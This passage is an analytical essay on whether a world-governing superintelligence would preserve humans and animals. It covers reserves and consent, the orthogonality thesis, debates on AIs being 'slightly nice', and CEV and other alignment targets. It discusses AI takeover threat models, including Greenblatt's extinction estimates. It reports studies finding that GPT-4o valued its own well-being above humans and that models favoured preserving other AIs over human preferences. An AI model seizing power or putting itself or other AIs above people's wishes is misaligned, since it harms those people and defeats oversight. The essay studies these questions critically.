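The authors call disempowerment relative if people stay rich but lose influence, and absolute if they can no longer meet even basic needs. They compare people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also recognises that humans could lose influence while staying numerous and prosperous, but counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence.

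The prediction is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress might not continue through the upheaval they describe. The assumption is less of a problem here, because a governing AI could exist only if technology had already advanced a long way.

If residents of a reserve live on payments from an AI-run state, they depend on that state for everything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. Residents would keep more influence if they grew their own food, maintained their own power stations and staffed their own courts, though they would probably live less comfortably. Secure borders could also help, because much of the pressure to hand work to AI comes from competition with rivals who have already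 done so. But residents might still hand over the work because it is easier, and neither measure would give them power over the governing AI.

### What a reserve owes its residents

A reserve that people cannot leave is a prison, even if it is pleasant. Residents need to be allowed to leave, to know what life outside is like, and to have somewhere to live there. This matters most for children, who did not choose the reserve and whose parents may not want them to hear about the alternatives.

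If people may leave, they should probably also be free to enhance themselves or upload their minds. The AI would then have to decide whether they keep their share of the reserve. If every copy of an uploaded person also received a full share, uploaded people could undo the original division by copying themselves to claim more and more of the reserve. The AI could prevent this by letting each uploaded person keep one share, to be divided among any copies they made.

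The right to have children raises the same problem. If a population of 8 billion doubled every 50 years, it would reach about 8 trillion after 500 years. Even if the reserve were the whole Milky Way, with room for ten billion people around every star, it would be full in less than 2,000 years, ignoring travel time. Any finite reserve would eventually need limits on births unless residents limited their own numbers. Humans could hardly object to such limits in principle if they had insisted on limits for digital minds. The rules could still allow every couple two children, which would give residents much of what they want from family life.

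Finally, people must be able to refuse. An AI that offers longer life or a happier brain should accept "no", even if it expects that the person would be grateful for the change afterwards. It should also not wear people down by asking every day in ever more persuasive ways.

### The dispute over the Sun

In 2025, people online argued about whether an advanced AI would dismantle the Sun for energy and building material. One predicted that it probably would within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains nearly all the usable matter and energy within four light-years. Others thought it would take longer.

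Participants disagreed about people who want to keep living on Earth. One expected that a large majority would want to live there in their own bodies and have children, and that under any even partly democratic system they would never vote to dismantle the Sun within a few years. He added that natural selection favours groups who want to live this way, so they are unlikely to disappear.

Another participant replied that artificial light could give people on Earth the same experience using less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A third asked whether letting the Amish keep the real Sun was worth losing 80 trillion stars, his estimate of how many would drift out of reach during a two-year delay. His opponent answered that the AI could start with Alpha Centauri, or with 0.1% of the Sun, which nobody on Earth would notice. If that is right, the delay might put far fewer than 80 trillion stars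 out of reach.

Artificial light could preserve residents' welfare, but it would make them more dependent on the AI. An AI powerful enough to dismantle the Sun could also shade the Earth, so in one sense people would depend on its restraint either way. But the Sun would keep shining if the AI broke down or lost interest, while lamps would need somebody to maintain them. People who care about self-government therefore have a reason to prefer protections that don't require the AI to keep acting.

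A harder question is how many people it should take to veto the change. If one were enough, a single objector could keep the Sun as it is for everyone. If a majority could decide, people who had moved into computers might outvote those who stayed on Earth. One participant compared such objections to opposition to new housing, which he thought a good democracy should sometimes override. But unlike most new housing, this change would make its opponents depend on the builder for daylight.

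### Permanence and revision

The easier a guarantee is to change, the less it protects people who have no other power. But a guarantee that nobody can change may preserve a mistake forever. Sparrow raises this problem for any attempt to make an AI's motives permanent, because the AI's fixed idea of our interests might differ from ours. For example, an AI that had to preserve life on Earth exactly as it is might protect factory farms and their owners.

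A review after a set period seems an obvious compromise. If the AI kept a reserve of 0.01% of its resources for a million years before deciding whether to continue, and resources remained usable for at least a billion years, the delay would use at most about a ten-millionth of the total. Wrongly ending humankind would be harder to correct, because the AI could not easily bring back the same people or their way of life.

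But a review also gives the stronger side a date on which it can cancel the agreement. Mohseni describes the general problem that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. It would be safer if the AI could reduce the reserve only with the consent of the people living there, however many votes digital minds had. Basic protections against killing, eviction and forced uploading could be permanent, while rules about farming, births and trade could be changed.

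Animals cannot consent, so someone would have to represent them in any revision. Humans can consent, but an AI that needs their consent would have a reason to produce people who give it. It could do this through schooling, companionship or embryo selection, over so many generations that nobody noticed. A consent requirement therefore protects people only if it also limits how far the AI may shape what they want.

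## Would an AI protect them if nobody built that in?

Reserves and consent rules matter most if an AI would not protect humans and animals anyway. If every sufficiently intelligent AI came to care about them, its makers could safely leave preservation out of its aims. But if intelligence does not produce that concern, someone has to build it in before the AI gains lasting control.

### Intelligence and goals

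The usual reason to doubt that an AI would protect humans and other sentient animals without being built to is the orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be enormously skilled at these and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

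Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But these exceptions give us no reason to think a superintelligence would care about humans.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was right, an AI could learn all the truths about ethics and have no desire to act on them. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an AI might have stronger desires that override this motivation. It might also plan extremely well without ever forming those beliefs.

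The thesis implies that a superintelligence could be indifferent to us, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. The way people build AI might make some goals far more likely than others.

### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepts much of what Bostrom says but thinks an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom does. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

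Learning a final goal seems impossible at first. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is coherence. The AI adjusts its beliefs and its half-specified goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. He then argues that coherence leads to ethics:

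1. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its own future self and a successor that carries on its goal.
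3. The AI is itself a successor of the people who designed it, so what they wanted helps to settle what its goal is.
4. Its designers' goals are connected with other people's in the same way. Looking for a goal that fits with everyone's is at least close to ethical reasoning.

The paperclip AI would then make useful paperclips, and there would still be people to use them. Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

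He admits that the argument fails for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to learn. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

The third step looks weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, yet we care about things that used to go along with fitness and hardly at all about fitness itself (*Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Learning about evolution doesn't convince people who use contraceptives that they have misunderstood their own goals. Petersen could reply that designers, unlike evolution, have intentions. But people can coherently reject their creators' intentions, as when a woman whose parents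 had her so that she would take over the farm becomes a dentist instead.

Even an ethical AI might not preserve humans. If it concluded that the total view was correct, it would have the same reasons to replace us as a human who holds that view. Petersen's version of ethics would protect living individuals better, because it starts from the goals creatures already have, and most people want to go on living. But, like a person-affecting view, it would protect the species only as far as someone wanted it to continue. Someone who accepted the 30% figure and gave even odds that ethics forbids replacement should put the chance of protection by this route at 15%.

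### Why an indifferent AI would not pay a small cost

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, disputes some people's expectation that an AI would leave us alone simply because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, the same fraction as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

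Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked, but Yudkowsky argues that he would have to want to, and that being rich gives him very little reason to. Random generosity would not help us much either. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time, his money would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

An AI that did care about us could sustain us with a small part of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than that, but one planet would still be plenty.

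Yudkowsky compares an AI that wants every last bit of sunlight to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings but fights for every pawn because that is how its search for winning positions works. A version that let you have a pawn once it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build. He expects AIs to become more persistent as companies keep training them on harder problems. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort.

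This is a good reason to expect powerful AIs to be relentless. But an AI could pursue many goals relentlessly, and one of them could be about humans.

Others hope humans could pay for the sunlight by trading. Under the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45 to end up with the same food.

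However, the principle compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and an AI could also take our resources. Suppose humans could use Earth's sunlight to make things worth 5 units to the AI, and the AI could use the same sunlight to make things worth 1,000. The AI would gain at most 5 units by trading with us and 1,000 by taking the sunlight.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about self-interest. In his economic model, a greedy superintelligence does not take everything in three situations. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits how badly each AI treats them. If one AI has everyone trapped, it has a stake in what they produce, so it behaves like a rational autocrat rather than a raider. If it has no long-term stake, people can threaten to withhold what they would produce later.

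A governing AI has no rivals, so the first situation doesn't apply to it. The other two depend on people producing something the AI could not produce more efficiently if it used their land and energy. As in Mohseni's model, people's bargaining power would shrink as the AI needed human workers less.

### How much concern would be enough?

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the AI doesn't care about us at all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned that assumption in an exchange with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, Christiano's position is that AIs will plausibly be somewhat nice to us, as we are somewhat nice to animals.

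Christiano argues that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones, and would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on satisfying those wants. Humans are the only minds this capable that we know of, so it seems rash to be confident that AIs will have none of this concern. AIs also learn by imitating human writing, and people train them to treat humans well. Even so, Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

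Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, quantifies a similar view. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions, keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion into space by less than a month. If resources stay usable for at least a billion years, a month is less than one ten-billionth of the time available. He estimates that, in total, the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could ever reach.

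An AI might have a slight motive to pay this cost for several reasons:

- It might care about people a little for their own sake.
- It might meet aliens who care about us and would reward it for sparing us.
- It might engage in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate do each other favours because each can predict how the other will behave.
- It might suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who will reward it for sparing us.

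Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance of some such motive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to stop the AIs' industrial expansion from killing most people. After allowing for stronger motives and for other ways people could die, he arrives at these chances of extinction following a takeover:

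| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | 5% |
| AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Any of these | About 25% |

He also expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends heavily on the first guess. One reader accepted the outline of the argument but gave no more than a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Using that figure instead of 85% lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

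Greenblatt also describes cases in which slight concern would not save us. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, AIs racing each other might be unable to slow down, and an AI might never get around to such a minor priority. A governing AI that already had lasting control would not be racing anyone, but it could still be impatient or careless.

Animals would be worse off than people. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and house us in a shelter, or keep us only as uploads, which might take as little as a trillionth of its resources. An AI that cared slightly about humans and not at all about other animals would have no reason to save the oceans for whales.

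### Soares's answer

Soares doubts that an AI with a little concern for humans would have the right kind. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that niceness is not a single scale. An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't 95% nice, because it may behave that way for many reasons. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares says there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, most of which would go badly for us. An AI might grant wishes that people had not thought through, and it is unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve.

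He also thinks the AI might prefer to spend our small share on something similar to us that it liked better. He suspects that if we met a young alien species, we would try to teach them about friendship instead of giving them what they asked for.

The same degree of concern can lead to opposite results. Suppose two AIs care about humans a millionth as much as they care about paperclips. The first treats our survival as a single goal, worth a millionth of everything else it can achieve. It will leave us the sunlight, because taking it would add far less than that to its other goals. The second thinks each unit of energy does a million times more good in making paperclips than in helping humans, so it will never use any energy on us, however much it has.

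An AI could also learn both good and bad values from human writing. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* objects that an AI with a little human kindness could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin.

To show that we could expect protection, Christiano and Greenblatt would need evidence that training produces concern for the particular creatures that exist, and that this concern survives as the AI becomes much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps us alive. To support that claim, they need a reason to think that training on human writing would almost never produce the right kind of concern, not just that it isn't guaranteed to.

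Neither side has proved its case, but developers should give an AI the aim of protecting humans and other sentient animals whichever side is right. Even Greenblatt, the more hopeful of the two, expects a one in four chance of extinction if unaligned AIs take over.

### Would an AI find us interesting?

Another hope is that an AI would preserve us out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI could learn about the world without feeling fascinated by it, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. Even if it did value fascination, it could probably find or make things more fascinating than humans. Their more general objection to such hopes is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

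Even if an AI did find us interesting, that might not protect many of us. It could preserve the species by keeping a few thousand people to study, or keep only brain scans and historical records. Curiosity would give it little reason to keep all 8 billion of us alive. It might also harm the people it studied, as scientists often harm laboratory mice.

Van Belle (2026) gives a more specific version in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. Van Belle suggests that a superintelligence might be unable to reproduce some human experiences, such as heartbreak or the enjoyment of a good meal, because it has no biological body. It might then value us for having them. This would be a good reason to keep us if only biological brains could have such experiences, but in that case the argument for replacing us would already be weak. If digital minds could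 have them too, the AI could create as many of these experiences as it wanted without us.

An AI might also keep us because it is unsure what it will want later. *Epistle to the successor*, an appeal to a future AI, argues that an AI which expects to learn much more should keep its options open. Destroying Earth's living things and reviving them later might take more resources than sparing them, and revived humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. Unlike the hope about curiosity, this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to spare forests and whales as well as people. But as with species stored as DNA, the reason gets weaker as rebuilding gets easier, and it disappears once the AI is sure it will never want us back.

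### How people treat animals

Both hopeful and gloomy predictions often appeal to how humans treat animals. In a July 2026 draft paper, Van Belle develops this comparison into eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. He says no empirical evidence supports them, and gives each a confidence level he calls subjective.

He has high confidence in several principles that would help us: an AI might treat us well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well, it would value a variety of species to avoid losing something irreplaceable, and it would give beings the benefit of the doubt when unsure if they were sentient. But he is just as confident that it would put its own needs before ours. He has low confidence that more conscious beings are more moral, or that an AI would favour us because we made it.

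The hope that a successor would learn from how an AI had treated humans applies least to a governing AI. Such an AI has lasting control, so nothing more powerful will replace it unless it chooses to build a replacement, and it could design that replacement to be loyal.

Humans have a mixed record of protecting other animals. Van Belle reports that the public generally wants to reduce the suffering of animals it considers sentient, but supports much weaker protections for them than for people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that horses have survived because some people like them. Even so, the United States lost most of its horses after machines replaced them.

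*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests looking at cooperation between species. Some wolves leave baboons alone, and people look after bees. An AI might similarly spare us in case we turned out to be useful. The essay acknowledges that in some versions this would resemble domestication, which should worry us. There are a huge number of chickens because we find them useful, and most live in factory farms.

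The comparison with animals suggests two dangers. A useful species may survive in great numbers but live miserably. Others may die out because someone wanted their land, and people have wiped out many species without meaning to. The second danger seems greater for humans, because a governing AI would probably have little use for them.

### What current models prefer

No superintelligence exists yet, but researchers can test whether current models show any concern for humans and animals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, then gave each outcome a score to match the choices as closely as possible. Larger models' choices fitted a consistent set of scores better than smaller models' did, which suggests that the choices were not simply random.

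The scores also showed how much a model valued one life relative to another. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American and treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones. Probably no one at OpenAI intended either result, so training can apparently produce preferences that its designers never chose. But the model had to pick one option each time, which can make a weak preference look like a strong one, and its answers may not match what it would do if it had real power.

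Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues (2025) built AnimalHarmBench, a set of 4,350 questions, some from Reddit and others written by a model. AI judges assessed whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed considerably across models and kinds of animal. However, AI judges may share the blind spots of the models they assess, and advice about pets is weak evidence of how an AI would govern a planet.

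In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested AI models for speciesism using 1,003 test items and psychological questionnaires. The models usually identified speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify it for other animals. They scored slightly lower than people for speciesism on the questionnaires, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals.

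Van Belle cites newer work by Potter and colleagues (2026). He takes this to show that leading models seem to put preserving other AI models above human preferences. That would be a bad sign, but resisting an instruction to delete another model is different from putting AIs above human survival.

None of these tests shows what would happen if nobody built concern for humans into an AI. Companies train their models to imitate human writing and then to be considerate, so a kind answer could come from either stage of training. A fairer test would compare models before and after the second stage, but even this would not show whether their concern would last if they became much more powerful.

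In *Speciesism in AI*, models showed no preference for a human over an animal with equal mental abilities, and they tended to favour the animal when it was more capable. The paper tentatively suggests that the models go by mental capacity rather than species. An AI that kept this habit would put humans before mice, but it might also favour replacing humans with more capable digital minds.

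## What should an AI be aligned to if people disagree about this?

If an AI will reliably protect humans and animals only when it is designed to, its makers have to decide which aims to give it. Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, which does not settle what those aims should be. People who disagree about the total view, animals or digital minds will want the AI to have different aims.

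### Five possible aims

The makers of a governing AI could tell it to do any of the following:

1. Obey its operators.
2. Carry out humankind's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would agree on if they knew more, thought better and had grown further together.
3. Do what is morally right.
4. Follow humankind's CEV, but only within what is morally permissible, a combination that Nick Bostrom has suggested.
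5. Promote the good of all sentient beings.

OpenAI has described aligning superintelligence in terms close to the first aim, asking how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans "follow human intentions" (reported in Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, 2025). An obedient AI would protect people and animals only as far as its operators wanted it to. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues in *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that such an AI would probably make factory farming larger and more efficient. He notes that producers such as Tyson Foods and Mowi were already experimenting with AI systems for tasks including feeding animals and controlling them with sounds or electric shocks.

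To compare the aims, suppose that morality requires us to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, as in Bostrom's hedonium example. In the wording Haggstrom quotes, any act that falls short of this is impermissible.

| Aim | What humans depend on | What other animals depend on | If the true morality favours hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey operators | The operators' orders | The operators' orders | Nothing changes unless the operators want hedonium |
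| Follow CEV | What people would want on reflection | How much people would care about animals on reflection | People might still choose to live |
| Do what is right | The true morality | The true morality | Everyone dies |
| Follow CEV within what is permissible | How much choice the true morality leaves us | The same, and how we would use that choice | Everyone dies |
| Promote the good of all sentient beings | How the AI weighs existing beings against possible ones | The same | Everyone dies if the AI simply adds up pleasure |

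Bostrom's combination gives the same result as the third aim here because the theory permits only the best act, whatever people wish. The combination would protect us much better if the true morality allowed people to keep what they need even when others could make better use of it. But nobody can check whether it does before choosing the aim, because the purpose of the aim is to have the AI find out.

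Haggstrom describes an even worse case, in which the theory is true and every possible life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible balance is then zero, which requires that no sentient beings exist, so the AI would try to exterminate them all. Most of us think our lives are better than that, but Haggstrom points out that evolution might have misled us about how happy we are.

Haggstrom is also inclined to think there is no objective morality. If an AI with the third or fourth aim found that there is none, it would need other instructions, and he suggests it could shut down or do something we had already judged harmless. But an AI that was by then running the world's power stations and hospitals could not safely shut down, so its makers would still have to choose another aim for it.

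### How coherent extrapolated volition works

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) uses an example to distinguish a person's decision from their volition. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Knowing the facts is not always enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred became that person, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

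An AI following CEV would model how each living person's wishes would change in these ways, including through contact with other people, and look for where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky does not want a simple majority vote, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. He also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

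This would probably protect living people well, since nearly everyone wants to live and few would stop wanting to after learning more. The fate of the species is less clear. If people would accept Shiller's argument for a planned extinction after thinking it over, the AI would help them carry it out. Yudkowsky also expects even a good future to shock us in some way. For example, he suggests everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not".

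He does not recommend CEV for the first advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, advises developers to begin with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and to attempt CEV only when they are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated aim.

### Why only living humans would count

CEV starts from the wishes of everyone now alive and nobody else. Yudkowsky's main reason is to avoid a fight over who controls the AI. Each of us might prefer an AI that followed our own volition, but we have no good argument to persuade everyone else to accept that, so including everyone is an obvious compromise.

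He tests this by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda if its members were about to build a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake. He would want them to work out what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than write their present values into it. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it himself.

Arbital also gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong that they matter morally, and if we are right, people's extrapolated wishes will protect them anyway. The mammals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange and could even include ruling over other suffering animals. And someone who wants to protect animals has no special right to have that goal written in from the start, when other people must use their share of influence to get what they want.

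The first two reasons could also justify leaving out most humans. A small group of developers could say that they might be wrong to include everyone, that their own extrapolated wishes would correct the mistake, and that other people's wishes might be horrible. Arbital acknowledges this and relies mainly on the third reason, which is that animals are not sponsoring the project and will not get angry if we leave them out.

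But babies and people in uncontacted tribes are not sponsoring it either, and CEV includes them. Arbital's reasons for including them are that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems unfair, that they will live in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might object. Animals will live in that future too, and many people would object on their behalf. So the main argument for leaving animals out is that it makes agreement among humans easier. Even that is debatable, because, as a commenter on Arbital points out, giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who might then oppose the plan.

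### Would human wishes protect animals?

Yudkowsky thinks a minority could protect animals under CEV. He has in mind something like a parliament in which each side has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues it cares about most. Once a superintelligence can provide good food without farms, most people will gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to stop it.

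This argument is plausible for factory farms, but not for wild animals. Many people love wilderness and would use their influence to keep it as it is, so those who want to reduce wild-animal suffering would face strong opposition. People who want to use the land for digital minds might side with them, and that alliance could end the suffering without preserving the animals.

Digital minds would be at risk too. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would be kind on reflection. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm any of the people whose wishes count. As a safeguard, Arbital suggests that the AI also extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and discard the result if they would reject it. The AI would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would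 ignore everyone else if given the power. This might save the digital minds, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

Bargaining can also reward cruelty, as Thomas Cederborg has pointed out. Suppose that if the parliament fails to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. One person in a hundred wants everyone else to suffer, and can do 100 units of harm with resources that would otherwise do one unit of good. If the other 99% all want the same thing, the lottery is worth this much to them:

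0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Since this is worse than getting nothing, they would be better off giving the cruel 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky accepts this as a good reason not to use such a lottery as the starting point. People bargaining on behalf of animals would have the same problem if a few others strongly wanted animals to suffer.

### Giving animals and digital minds a say

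In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes that the AI should extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings, which he calls Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He criticizes the usual version, which includes only humans, by imagining one that includes only men. Women's interests would then count only as far as men would care about them on reflection. Men might care a great deal, but it would be wrong to take that risk if we could include everyone.

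Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater, because we already make billions of them suffer for the taste of meat. He is most worried about suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth, for instance if wildlife spreads to other planets. It would also be easier to cause such suffering in animals and digital minds than in humans, because software is easy to copy, wild populations can sustain themselves without help, and it may be unclear whether the victims feel anything. Moret argues that the AI would almost certainly prevent the suffering if the victims' own wishes counted.

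To extrapolate a squirrel's wishes, the AI would model the squirrel's mind in detail and then improve the model, for instance by giving it more knowledge and time to think, without changing the squirrel itself. Moret admits that we have no idea what the improved model would want, but points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either.

Yudkowsky says, however, that extrapolation has to start from a person's own idea of what it means to be wiser. Fred has such an idea, even if it is crude, but a squirrel presumably does not, so the programmers would have to decide what a wiser squirrel is like. The result might reflect their ideas more than the squirrel's nature. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else.

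It would be safer to rely on what we can tell about a squirrel as it is. It avoids pain, looks for food and tries to escape predators. An AI could give weight to these interests without working out how a much cleverer squirrel would want to govern the universe, just as a court can protect a baby even though the baby has no political opinions.

A broad base would also leave humans heavily outnumbered. Tomasik estimates that there are about 1,500 wild vertebrates for every human, so with one vote each, humans would have less than 0.1% of the votes, even without counting insects. In a reply to a reader, Moret accepts that ants or dust mites might take over if the AI simply satisfied creatures' current wishes. He thinks this is much less clear if the AI extrapolates their wishes, because the modeled ants might want to raise real ants to a superhuman level. But superhuman ants would need resources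 too, so this is not very reassuring.

Digital minds might eventually outnumber even ants. If the AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could make this easy for itself by creating trillions of minds with very simple wishes. Moret proposes that at each moment the AI should follow only the wishes of beings who already exist. New minds would get a say once they existed, and existing beings would know this when deciding whether to allow their creation.

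This would stop the AI from choosing its own voters, but existing voters could still choose future ones. If most existing minds were digital and wanted more minds like themselves, they could enlarge their majority at every step. Moret trusts that extrapolated voters would decide against this, but that depends on what they want. Weighting species equally would not solve the problem, because it would give humans the same say as any one species of beetle.

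Moret's proposal is better at preventing suffering than at keeping anyone in existence. Squirrels' strong wish not to suffer gives an AI no reason to let their population continue, since the AI could end it painlessly. Moret thinks well-informed voters would not choose to kill and replace all sentient beings, and says that nobody seriously defends doing so. But simple utilitarianism implies it if digital minds would get much more welfare from the same resources, and Shiller defends a version of replacement in which nobody has to be killed.

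Moret is also unsure whether anyone should try to carry out his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to notice their suffering. A programming error might make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted, which would be worst if the original aim had included everyone. Supporters of the human-only version might also resist so strongly that animals ended up worse off than if nobody had tried.

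### An AI that cares about sentient life

The AI could instead care about sentient beings directly, without asking what anyone would want on reflection. Kateman calls this "sentient alignment" and says it might lead an AI to close zoos, ban animal testing or destroy some ecosystems to reduce the suffering in them. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever also proposed in 2025 that we build an AI that cares about sentient life.

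One objection to an AI giving every sentient being equal weight is that most of them may one day be AIs, because digital minds need so little energy. Human interests would then count for almost nothing whenever they conflicted with the interests of those AIs.

In a podcast interview that the Los Angeles Times quotes, Peter Singer says it matters more that a superintelligence be benevolent than that humans control it. Human interests would count, and if the interests of animals or AIs sometimes outweighed them, he thinks "that would still be a good outcome". This is consistent with his rejection of speciesism. But being outweighed could mean that humans give up some land or their lives, and people who accept the first need not accept the second.

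"Care about sentient life" is too vague as an instruction, because whether an AI that followed it would protect us depends on what caring involves. A doctor who cares about her patients does not kill one of them to make room for two who would enjoy life more. An AI that cared about sentient beings in this way would protect the humans, animals and digital minds that existed, however many there were, but an AI that cared only about the total amount of well-being would not.

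### Leaving the choice to many people

Another response to disagreement is to avoid giving the AI a single idea of the good. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take this approach in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to support "human and ecological flourishing", but to let people and communities decide what flourishing means for them. They also want many centres of oversight, so that no one institution can impose its values.

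This would help prevent an AI from treating everyone as a patient in need of improvement. It is harder to apply to a governing AI, because communities could make their own choices only as long as the AI let them. Animals also cannot say what flourishing means for them, and what suits an ecosystem may not suit the animals in it.

Zeng and colleagues want humans and AIs to shape shared values together. They argue that human values must change as AI develops, but that humans should still make the ultimate decisions. That final say would protect us much less if the AI had already shaped what we want. Animals would also still depend on how much people care about them, as they do under CEV.

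### Bostrom's cosmic host

All these aims begin with beings on Earth or minds that we or our AIs might create. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that this may be too narrow. He defines the cosmic host as whatever beings have the most influence over reality as a whole, such as advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many civilisations.

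These beings might have norms for living together, and Bostrom thinks we would have reason to respect those norms. Similarly, if everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The host may also know more about morality than we do. He therefore thinks it may be selfish and unwise to build a superintelligence that cares only about humans and other beings from Earth. He thinks it should be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates with others and does not insist on having its own way.

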